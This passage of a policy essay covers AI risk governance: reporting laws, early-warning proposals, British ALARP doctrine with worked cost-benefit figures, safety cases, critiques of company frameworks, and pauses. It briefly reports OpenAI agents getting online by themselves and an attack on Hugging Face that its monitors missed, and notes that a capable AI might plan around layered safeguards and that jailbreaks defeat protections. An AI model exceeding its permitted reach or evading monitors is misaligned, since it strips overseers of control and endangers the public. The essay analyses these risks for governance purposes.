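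The full outside review in Anthropic's policy would be stricter. Reviewers would receive an almost unredacted report and have 30 days to comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. Neither they nor their organisation could have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, would have to approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's executives would still make the final decision about the model. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the unredacted METR report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested. He has also credited the company with publishing alarming details in August that it had no duty to disclose.

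### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union and California have turned parts of this voluntary system into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate the models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. A developer can show that it complies by signing the Act's Code of Practice, and signatories must give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. They must also file a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

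California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

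These summaries come closest to an early-warning duty, because most of the other reports follow an incident, and a doubling in the pace of research isn't one. The penalties are also small. Stelling and colleagues note that a company that violates its own framework in California faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. By comparison, Anthropic offered $100 million in free use of its models for Project Glasswing. Punishing companies for breaking their own commitments also gives them a reason to keep those commitments vague.

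The most definite public statement about Anthropic's threshold appeared in a document for investors. Companies that sell shares must disclose material risks and can face heavy liability for misleading buyers, so Anthropic had a strong reason to be exact. These rules apply only to companies that sell securities to the public, and they exist to protect investors. Still, this case shows that developers can disclose a threshold promptly when the law gives them reason to.

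### Proposals for shared warning systems

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that decision-makers tie their plans to observable triggers. For example, they say planners should revise any assumption that AGI is far off if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

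Neither trigger seems distant. If "several weeks" means at least 80 working hours, the best public models would complete tidy tasks of that length with a 50% success rate by about May 2027 at the present rate of progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led 26% of the company's research and development in August. But "led" may not mean the same as "substantially automated", and planners would need one definition before they could agree that the trigger had been met.

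Sarma and colleagues at RAND therefore want developers to start measuring how far their research is automated, in a standard format, even if they don't yet share the results. They consider this automation the most relevant leading indicator of a rapid rise in AI ability. Each company has reasons to hold back, since the figures could help competitors or attract regulators, so the researchers suggest a joint voluntary commitment or an agreement arranged by a government. They also think yearly assessments would be too slow if AGI could come in the late 2020s, and want analysts to follow several indicators continuously, as financial traders do.

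Common measurements would also show whether risk is building up at several companies at once. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) compares the present rules to bank regulation before the 2008 crisis, when supervisors examined banks one by one and missed the dangers they shared. In AI, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on similar systems elsewhere before any company has finished its own review. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies judge their risk partly by comparison with competitors, so they could all relax their precautions together.

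Mehta's system would focus on models that companies use internally, which are usually the most capable and the least regulated. Company staff, researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control and security breaches to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass each report to a group of specialists, for example in hacking or biology, who had agreed beforehand what to do. Such a group could have helped at OpenAI, where different teams had different pieces of the evidence before the attack on Hugging Face.

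The second part borrows from the rule that banks with riskier assets must hold more capital. AI companies would instead hold "buffers" of testing, audits and restrictions, which would depend partly on a measure of the damage a misaligned model could do:

compute at risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

The score multiplies a model's compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 scores 4. If the company connects it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.5, it scores 40 and needs much larger buffers. Another measure counts hours of adversarial testing but gives less weight to hours when testers had poor access to the model, so 1,000 hours by outsiders who can only send it ordinary requests count as 200. If AI ability surged across the industry, the coordinator could raise every large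 company's buffers at once, as bank regulators can when lending grows too fast.

Mehta's index could miss part of the shared build-up it is meant to detect, because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems so far. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay the same. Reach can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as it did when OpenAI's agents got online by themselves. Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models, so that none scores as harmless just because it is isolated, but admits that the weights are placeholders.

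Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, should receive the reports, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, should assess them. Neither agency can currently compel a company to report an AI incident, so the system would begin as a voluntary trial.

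## What "reasonably practicable" demands and where mitigation stops

Even with a perfect warning system, a company would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risks it detects. Under British safety law, which covers everything from ladders to nuclear reactors, an employer must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. The statutory phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so for them the standard is more a benchmark than a law. It is useful because a company must take a safety measure unless it can justify leaving it out.

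### Edwards and gross disproportion

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a court case about a death in a coal mine. A section of underground roadway collapsed and killed a Mr Edwards as he walked along it, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* reports that the Board thought shoring up the roadway would cost too much. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, a mine owner had to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr.

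The Court of Appeal explained in 1949 how to judge such a defence. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner may omit a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that cost counts for less as the risk increases.

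The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of this law, says a company's ability to pay is irrelevant, so a poor company must meet the same standard as a rich one. It also says that doing what everyone else in the industry does is no defence, because a universal practice can still be a bad one. If several measures pass the test, the HSE says the company must choose whichever leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

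HSE has no formula for deciding when costs are grossly disproportionate to benefits. As a starting point, it cites figures from the 1987 public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under those figures, the ratio of costs to benefits, called the disproportion factor, could be up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high risks to the public.

Not everyone accepts that the disproportion has to be gross. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 remark from Britain's highest court that the gross disproportion test is "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Nail's law firm campaigned for a plain test of proportionality, which a government taskforce on nuclear regulation then recommended. In March 2026, the UK government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to define "grossly disproportionate" in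 law for nuclear employers, aiming to finish by the end of the year. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, advises some scepticism when ministers describe caution as inefficiency, since a nuclear failure could be catastrophic. If the factor for high public risks fell from ten to one, the most a company had to spend on a given safety gain would fall by 90%.

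### Three bands of risk

HSE also considers how large a risk is to begin with. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, sorts risks into three bands.

| Band | One person's yearly risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The company must reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company must reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it regularly |
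| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

HSE treats the figures as guidelines. Most industries have risks far below the upper limit. In 1999–2000, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

The bands give strange results for a rare disaster with a huge number of victims. A million deaths would be one person in 8,000 worldwide. If such a disaster had a 1 in 125 chance of happening each year, the average person's annual risk of dying in it would be 1 in a million. That is on the edge of "broadly acceptable", but hardly anyone would accept a million deaths every 125 years on those grounds.

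HSE therefore has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster that killed a million people would be intolerable above 1 in 100 million a year, a limit 800,000 times stricter than the one based on individual risk. This extrapolation is rough, because HSE derived its figure from the chemical plants at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not suit other hazards. Anyone who applies these bands to AI has to choose between the two approaches, and that choice matters more than almost any detail of the calculation.

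This problem does not arise for human extinction, because each person's risk equals the risk of the event. McCaslin and colleagues' study gives estimates of 0.25% from superforecasters and about 17% from experts. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, these come to roughly 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 400 a year. The superforecasters' figure falls in the tolerable band, but the experts' figure is 25 times the public limit, so by HSE's criteria the experts should want the activity changed or stopped before anyone considers the cost of safeguards.

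Whether a risk is in the top band matters a great deal for a company whose purpose is to build AGI. HSE says that if a business can achieve its essential purpose only with a particular design, HSE could not reject that design and could only ask how to reduce its risks. Weighing costs would therefore lead to more safeguards but never to a ban.

HSE considers a ban when nobody can be confident that any control would work, or when the public will not accept the risk even with controls. Such bans are rare, but regulations of 1967 prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that is very hard to contain. HSE also says that some consequences may be "too extreme, however small the likelihood", a description that could also apply to the worst outcomes people fear from AI.

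### A worked example

Suppose tighter security around a model would cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 1 in 100,000. On average, that saves 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 lives a year. Economists call these "statistical lives", because nobody can say whose they are. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, which is roughly £2 million after inflation, so the benefit is £20 million a year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company must pay for the security if it costs up to £200 million a year.

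highest required cost = cut in probability × deaths × value of preventing a death × disproportion factor

The weak point is the cut in probability. The table makes it a thousand times smaller and a thousand times larger.

| Cut in the yearly chance of a million deaths | Statistical lives saved a year | Benefit a year | Highest required cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | £20,000 | £200,000 |
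| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £20 million | £200 million |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | £20 billion | £200 billion |

The top figure might pay for one or two security engineers, while the bottom one is close to the yearly budget of the health service in England. No one can measure which row is right, and even careful forecasters disagree. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was 68 times the superforecasters'.

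HSE expects companies to vary their uncertain inputs in this way before they reject a measure. Companies can learn more by working out how large a cut in risk would make the measure compulsory. A measure that costs £1 million a year is compulsory if it cuts the chance of a million deaths by at least 1 in 20 million. OpenAI, for example, had not extended its monitors to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. If extending them cost £1 million a year, it would be hard to argue after that attack that the cut in risk was too small.

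If the measure cost £5 billion a year, it would have to cut the chance by at least 1 in 4,000, and informed people could disagree indefinitely about whether it would. The standard is therefore fairly clear about cheap safeguards and very unclear about expensive steps such as a long pause.

### "As far as possible" and precaution

A legislator could avoid weighing risk against cost by leaving cost out of the rule. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act would have required developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable because a developer can nearly always do a little more and the rule sets no stopping point.

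Evidence comes from medical device regulation. In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable". The standards body then clarified that economic considerations could play no part in Europe. The organisations that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risks. Some consultants advised their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document, which meant that companies went on weighing costs where regulators were less likely to see it.

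The surest way to reduce the risk of a catastrophic AI model as far as possible is not to build it. People who think that would be right should argue openly for a ban instead of reaching one through the wording of a safety rule. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which allowed for reasonableness. They also wanted regulators and the people affected to have a say in which risks are acceptable.

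The precautionary principle addresses uncertainty rather than cost. It allows authorities to act against a serious danger without waiting for scientific proof. When ordinary risk assessment is impossible, HSE bases its controls on credible scenarios, ranging from a likely worst case to the worst case possible. It may assume, for instance, that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. HSE becomes stricter as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations.

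This is a sensible way to treat a model that evaluators have not finished testing. But people can imagine a route from almost any new technology to disaster. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which scrutinises the British government's case for new rules, warns that people who misread the official criteria could use them to support any intervention where there is little evidence of a problem. The main protection against this is HSE's insistence on *credible* scenarios. AI-assisted hacking easily meets that standard, because evaluators have watched models complete each step of an attack. A scenario that relies on abilities no model has shown needs a good argument for why they would appear, and people will disagree about how good the argument is.

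### Objections to weighing risk against cost

The formula does not work when the possible harm is the death of everyone. Cutting the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million would save 8,000 statistical lives, so a company or government would have to spend up to £160 billion a year on it. A cut of 1 in 1,000 would justify £160 trillion, which is more than the whole world produces in a year. The value of preventing a death comes from decisions about road schemes, which make each traveller slightly safer while society carries on as before, so it was not meant to cover the loss of society itself. The sum also omits everyone not yet born, although the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects nuclear companies to protect future generations as effectively as the present one (*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*). For harms of this size, it makes more sense to set an upper limit on the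 risk than to put a price on reducing it.

Setting such a limit is easier where accidents have left a record. The US aviation regulator wants failures that would prevent a safe landing to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards that by testing parts until they break and learning from a huge number of flights. Nobody can collect statistics on human extinction, and evidence from earlier AI models applies less well to each new one because the models differ. HSE does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk, although a thorough search that keeps finding nothing does provide some. For novel hazards, ONR expects companies to reason from first principles instead of relying on established good practice.

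Companies also have a conflict of interest, because they estimate the costs and benefits of safeguards they would have to pay for. *Edwards* partly addresses this by putting the burden of proof on the owner. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* adds that a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. These rules work because an inspector can reject the company's reasoning and a court can overrule it, but an AI developer that decides a safeguard is too expensive usually faces neither check.

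Finally, weighing a risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it ignores who benefits and who bears the risk. Investors and customers receive much of the benefit of a new model, while people who have never used it share the danger. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers, and gains to others do not normally justify a risk above the public limit. Such a limit is a good answer in principle, but for AI someone still has to choose it and show that a company stays below it.

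### Risk thresholds and safety cases

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend setting such a limit by first choosing a risk threshold, the highest acceptable chance of a stated harm, and then working out which abilities and safeguards would keep a model below it. The companies' capability thresholds, by contrast, don't specify how much danger an ability brings.

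Suppose a government accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that a model enables a biological attack. Analysts guess that ten people a year would try to use the model for one, and that 1 in 100 of them would succeed if it answered every question. The yearly chance would then be about 10%, which is 1,000 times the limit. The developer would have to keep the model below that level of biological skill, or add safeguards that stop all but 1 in 1,000 attempts. The inputs are still guesses, but a terrorism expert can criticise the estimated number of attempts and a microbiologist the estimated success rate, which nobody can do with a single figure for "catastrophe".

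A limit chosen in advance also makes it harder for a company to judge a model's risk acceptable because it has already spent heavily on the model. But the company may produce a low risk estimate to stay within the limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) goes further and says that the government, not individual regulators, must define tolerable risk, though its aim was to make nuclear regulation less cautious.

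A company can use a safety case to show that it meets a limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. To satisfy ONR, a company has to explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. The company therefore bears the burden of proof, as in *Edwards*.

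Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both adopted the idea of a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think the AI versions have lost much of what makes it work. AI researchers usually write them to justify releasing a finished model, whereas engineers start a safety case at the design stage and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

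Feakins and colleagues also criticise a template in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Readers most need to see that argument, because a model can fail a test and still have the ability being tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it.

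Established practice also has problems. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case written merely to rubber-stamp a decision. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases have become too detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. It wants companies to own and understand them instead of having consultancies write them to tick boxes. Ryan Greenblatt objects that arguing for a conclusion harms people's judgment, and thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does collect evidence of risk, from the start of development. Good safety cases do, but a company racing to release a model seems more likely to produce one that doesn't.

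### The charge of unreasonable confidence

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes a more basic criticism of the companies' frameworks. It examines the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. The three writers are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, but speak only for themselves.

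They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, gets better at detecting mines, and takes precautions against those they can't detect. They found that most of the frameworks attempted the first, a few took some steps to improve detection, and precautions against undetected dangers were largely absent. None of the frameworks stated how much risk would remain after all the safeguards, or how much would be acceptable.

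Collman and colleagues show the overconfidence by adding the words they think the companies left out. Where Anthropic wrote that a set of safeguards "is appropriate" for its current models, they insert "we believe". Where Google DeepMind described its response to models that "pose" severe risks, they insert "we assess to". These small additions matter because a company that writes as if its tests reveal a model's true abilities has no reason to plan for the tests being wrong.

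Their best example is persuasion. Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues object that poor understanding is not evidence of low risk. Anthropic would have a reason to leave persuasion out if it could show that the chance of it causing a catastrophe was below some figure.

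This kind of omission distorts how a company weighs the costs of safeguards against their benefits. Suppose a company has identified half of the total danger. Some safeguards, such as strong security or slower releases, would also work against the unidentified half. A company that counts only known dangers will value these safeguards at half their worth and may reject some it ought to adopt.

Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate the total risk, including risk from sources nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Any estimate of unknown risks will be a guess, and Koessler and colleagues' worry about artificially low estimates fully applies to it. But once a company publishes a guess, others can dispute it. A rating such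 as "low", which Anthropic's August 2026 report gave to the risk from misalignment, can mean 1 in 50 to one reader and 1 in a million to another.

The three writers are less convincing about the companies' motives. They suspect that companies avoid giving such figures because honest ones would show that continuing is reckless. This may be true of some people, but companies that were simply uncertain would also give no figures. The writers also believe that superintelligence built with present understanding would most likely end in disaster, which many researchers dispute. Their complaint about missing estimates does not depend on that belief, and the companies could answer it without changing their minds about AI.

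### When safeguards come too late or stop working

A safeguard that is cheap now can be impossible a year later. HSE accepts that measures it would demand in a new plant may not be reasonable to fit to an old one. It also generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a yearly risk of death above 10 in a million. That is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public, partly because refusing permission costs little compared with altering occupied homes.

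AI developers are in a similar position. Before training, a company can cancel or redesign a dangerous model at modest cost. After training, it has already spent the money, and after release, its customers depend on the product. Early signs are valuable partly because they allow the company to decide while changes are still inexpensive.

Some safeguards may also stop working as models improve. Unlike the roof of a mine, a capable AI system might search for weaknesses in its safeguards, and so might the people who misuse it. Collman and colleagues say that protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, tend to fail within days or even minutes of release. They see no principled reason to expect that to change.

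Developers respond by adding layers of safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 99% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in a million gets through. If the same attacks defeat all three, one in a hundred gets through, 10,000 times as many. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure and usually reduce it by making the layers as different as possible, for example with a filter, a human reviewer and a locked door. Nobody knows how independent the layers would remain against a system that understands all three and can plan around them. METR judged that misalignment risk was low mainly because models were not capable enough, which suggests that developers have not yet had to depend much on their safeguards.

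Many safeguards cannot be applied to open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone with enough hardware can run the model. The developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer therefore has to take whatever precautions it can before publication.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution removed about a sixth of the increase. The weights became public on November 4. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining increase, and a developer can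 hardly remove that skill without ruining the product.

The best open models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a leading company that restricts a dangerous ability gives everyone else roughly that much time to prepare. Software companies can use the time to repair flaws, and DNA suppliers can use it to improve their screening, but the restriction achieves little if they don't.

### Pausing alone

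When safeguards are not ready, the remaining option is to wait. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a promise to plan and manage its finances so that it could pause training if necessary. Collman and colleagues noticed that this promise had been removed by March 2025, though the company still committed itself to pausing if it could not meet its own safety standards. The removal concerned them because no other framework had included a similar promise, and a pause is much harder to carry out without planning. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It now calls for a joint slowdown that the participants could verify.

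The usual argument for such a change is that if a careful company stops, careless ones will take the lead. Safety law can take this into account. If a measure shifts some of the same danger onto other people, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit. A factory that pumps its fumes outdoors protects its workers, but it has to count the harm to its neighbours. An AI company could likewise count any danger that its pause would create elsewhere.

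The company could not assume that a rise in a rival's risk would cancel out the fall in its own, though. Suppose that pausing removes a 2 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths from the company's own models, and that its customers and staff then strengthen a rival whose risk rises by 1 in 100,000. The pause still cuts the total risk by 1 in 100,000, as in the worked example. To show that its pause would be useless or harmful, the company would need evidence that the rival's risk would rise by at least as much as its own fell. The rival's existing risk does not count, because it would exist without the pause too.

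Critics saw the change as a broken promise. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision on pauses, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, according to the organisers' count in *AISN #86* (November 2026).

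Anthropic announced its pause in general releases twelve days after the statement. This shows that a company can take a costly step alone and without a binding commitment. But the statement objected to the race to build self-improving AI, and a company can keep building such AI internally during a release pause.

### Whether a joint pause would be practicable

A step that is grossly disproportionate for one company can be reasonable for all of them together. Suppose four companies lead the field and each would lose £5 billion by halting development for six months. If only one halts, the risk falls by 1 in 100,000, as above, and the most it would have to bear is £200 million. Halting would cost 25 times that, so British law would not require it.

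Now suppose all four companies halt and use the time to finish safeguards that none can finish during a race, so that the chance of a million deaths over the next year falls by 1 in 500. This saves 2,000 statistical lives, worth £4 billion. With a factor of ten, the halt is compulsory at any cost up to £40 billion. Together the companies would lose at most £20 billion, and probably less, because none would lose customers to the others.

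The figures are invented, but the reasons for the difference are real. Much of what a company loses by stopping alone is business that goes to a competitor, which is a loss to the company but not to society. If any one of the four could cause the disaster, stopping one also removes only part of the danger.

A joint halt also has downsides for other people. The UK government's plans for nuclear power repeat the phrase "delay has a cost", and supporters of rapid AI progress say the same about medicine. If delaying AI research by six months held back treatments that would have saved 2,000 people, there would be no benefit left in the example. The case for a joint halt therefore depends on the risk being large and on the companies using the time for safeguards they would not otherwise have had.

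The ordinary duty does not produce such a halt, because it falls on each company separately. ONR tells its inspectors that one site's justification should not include another site's sacrifice, and allows a combined justification only if both sites belong to the same legal entity. The UK government has found this too narrow even for nuclear sites. Managers currently need not consider how their precautions affect other programmes, so the government plans to have one body manage risk across all civil decommissioning and another across the defence programme. The equivalent for AI would be a regulator that could impose the same halt on every developer, so that no company would have to worry about losing its place to a domestic rival.

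Foreign rivals would remain, so governments would have to reach an agreement and check that everyone complied. If each of four developers had a 90% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all four did would be only 66%. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run, because it needs a lot of equipment and electricity. They would find it harder to detect a company quietly using its existing models to find better algorithms, which is the work a slowdown of self-improving AI would most need to stop.

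Proposed agreements are still far from a verified slowdown. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks would help verify a slowdown, but the announced aims do not include one.

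In September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so a halt enforced by both would deal with much of the problem of rivals. The incident channel is useful, but reports come after something has gone wrong.

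Negotiations over autonomous weapons suggest how long an international agreement on AI could take. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments took 13 years to agree to start developing rules. They gave experts two more years to write the text and did not decide whether it would be binding. At the current doubling time, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold in those two years. Governments that want the option of a joint halt would therefore have to agree on inspections, and on the signs that would trigger a halt, well before they were sure they needed one.
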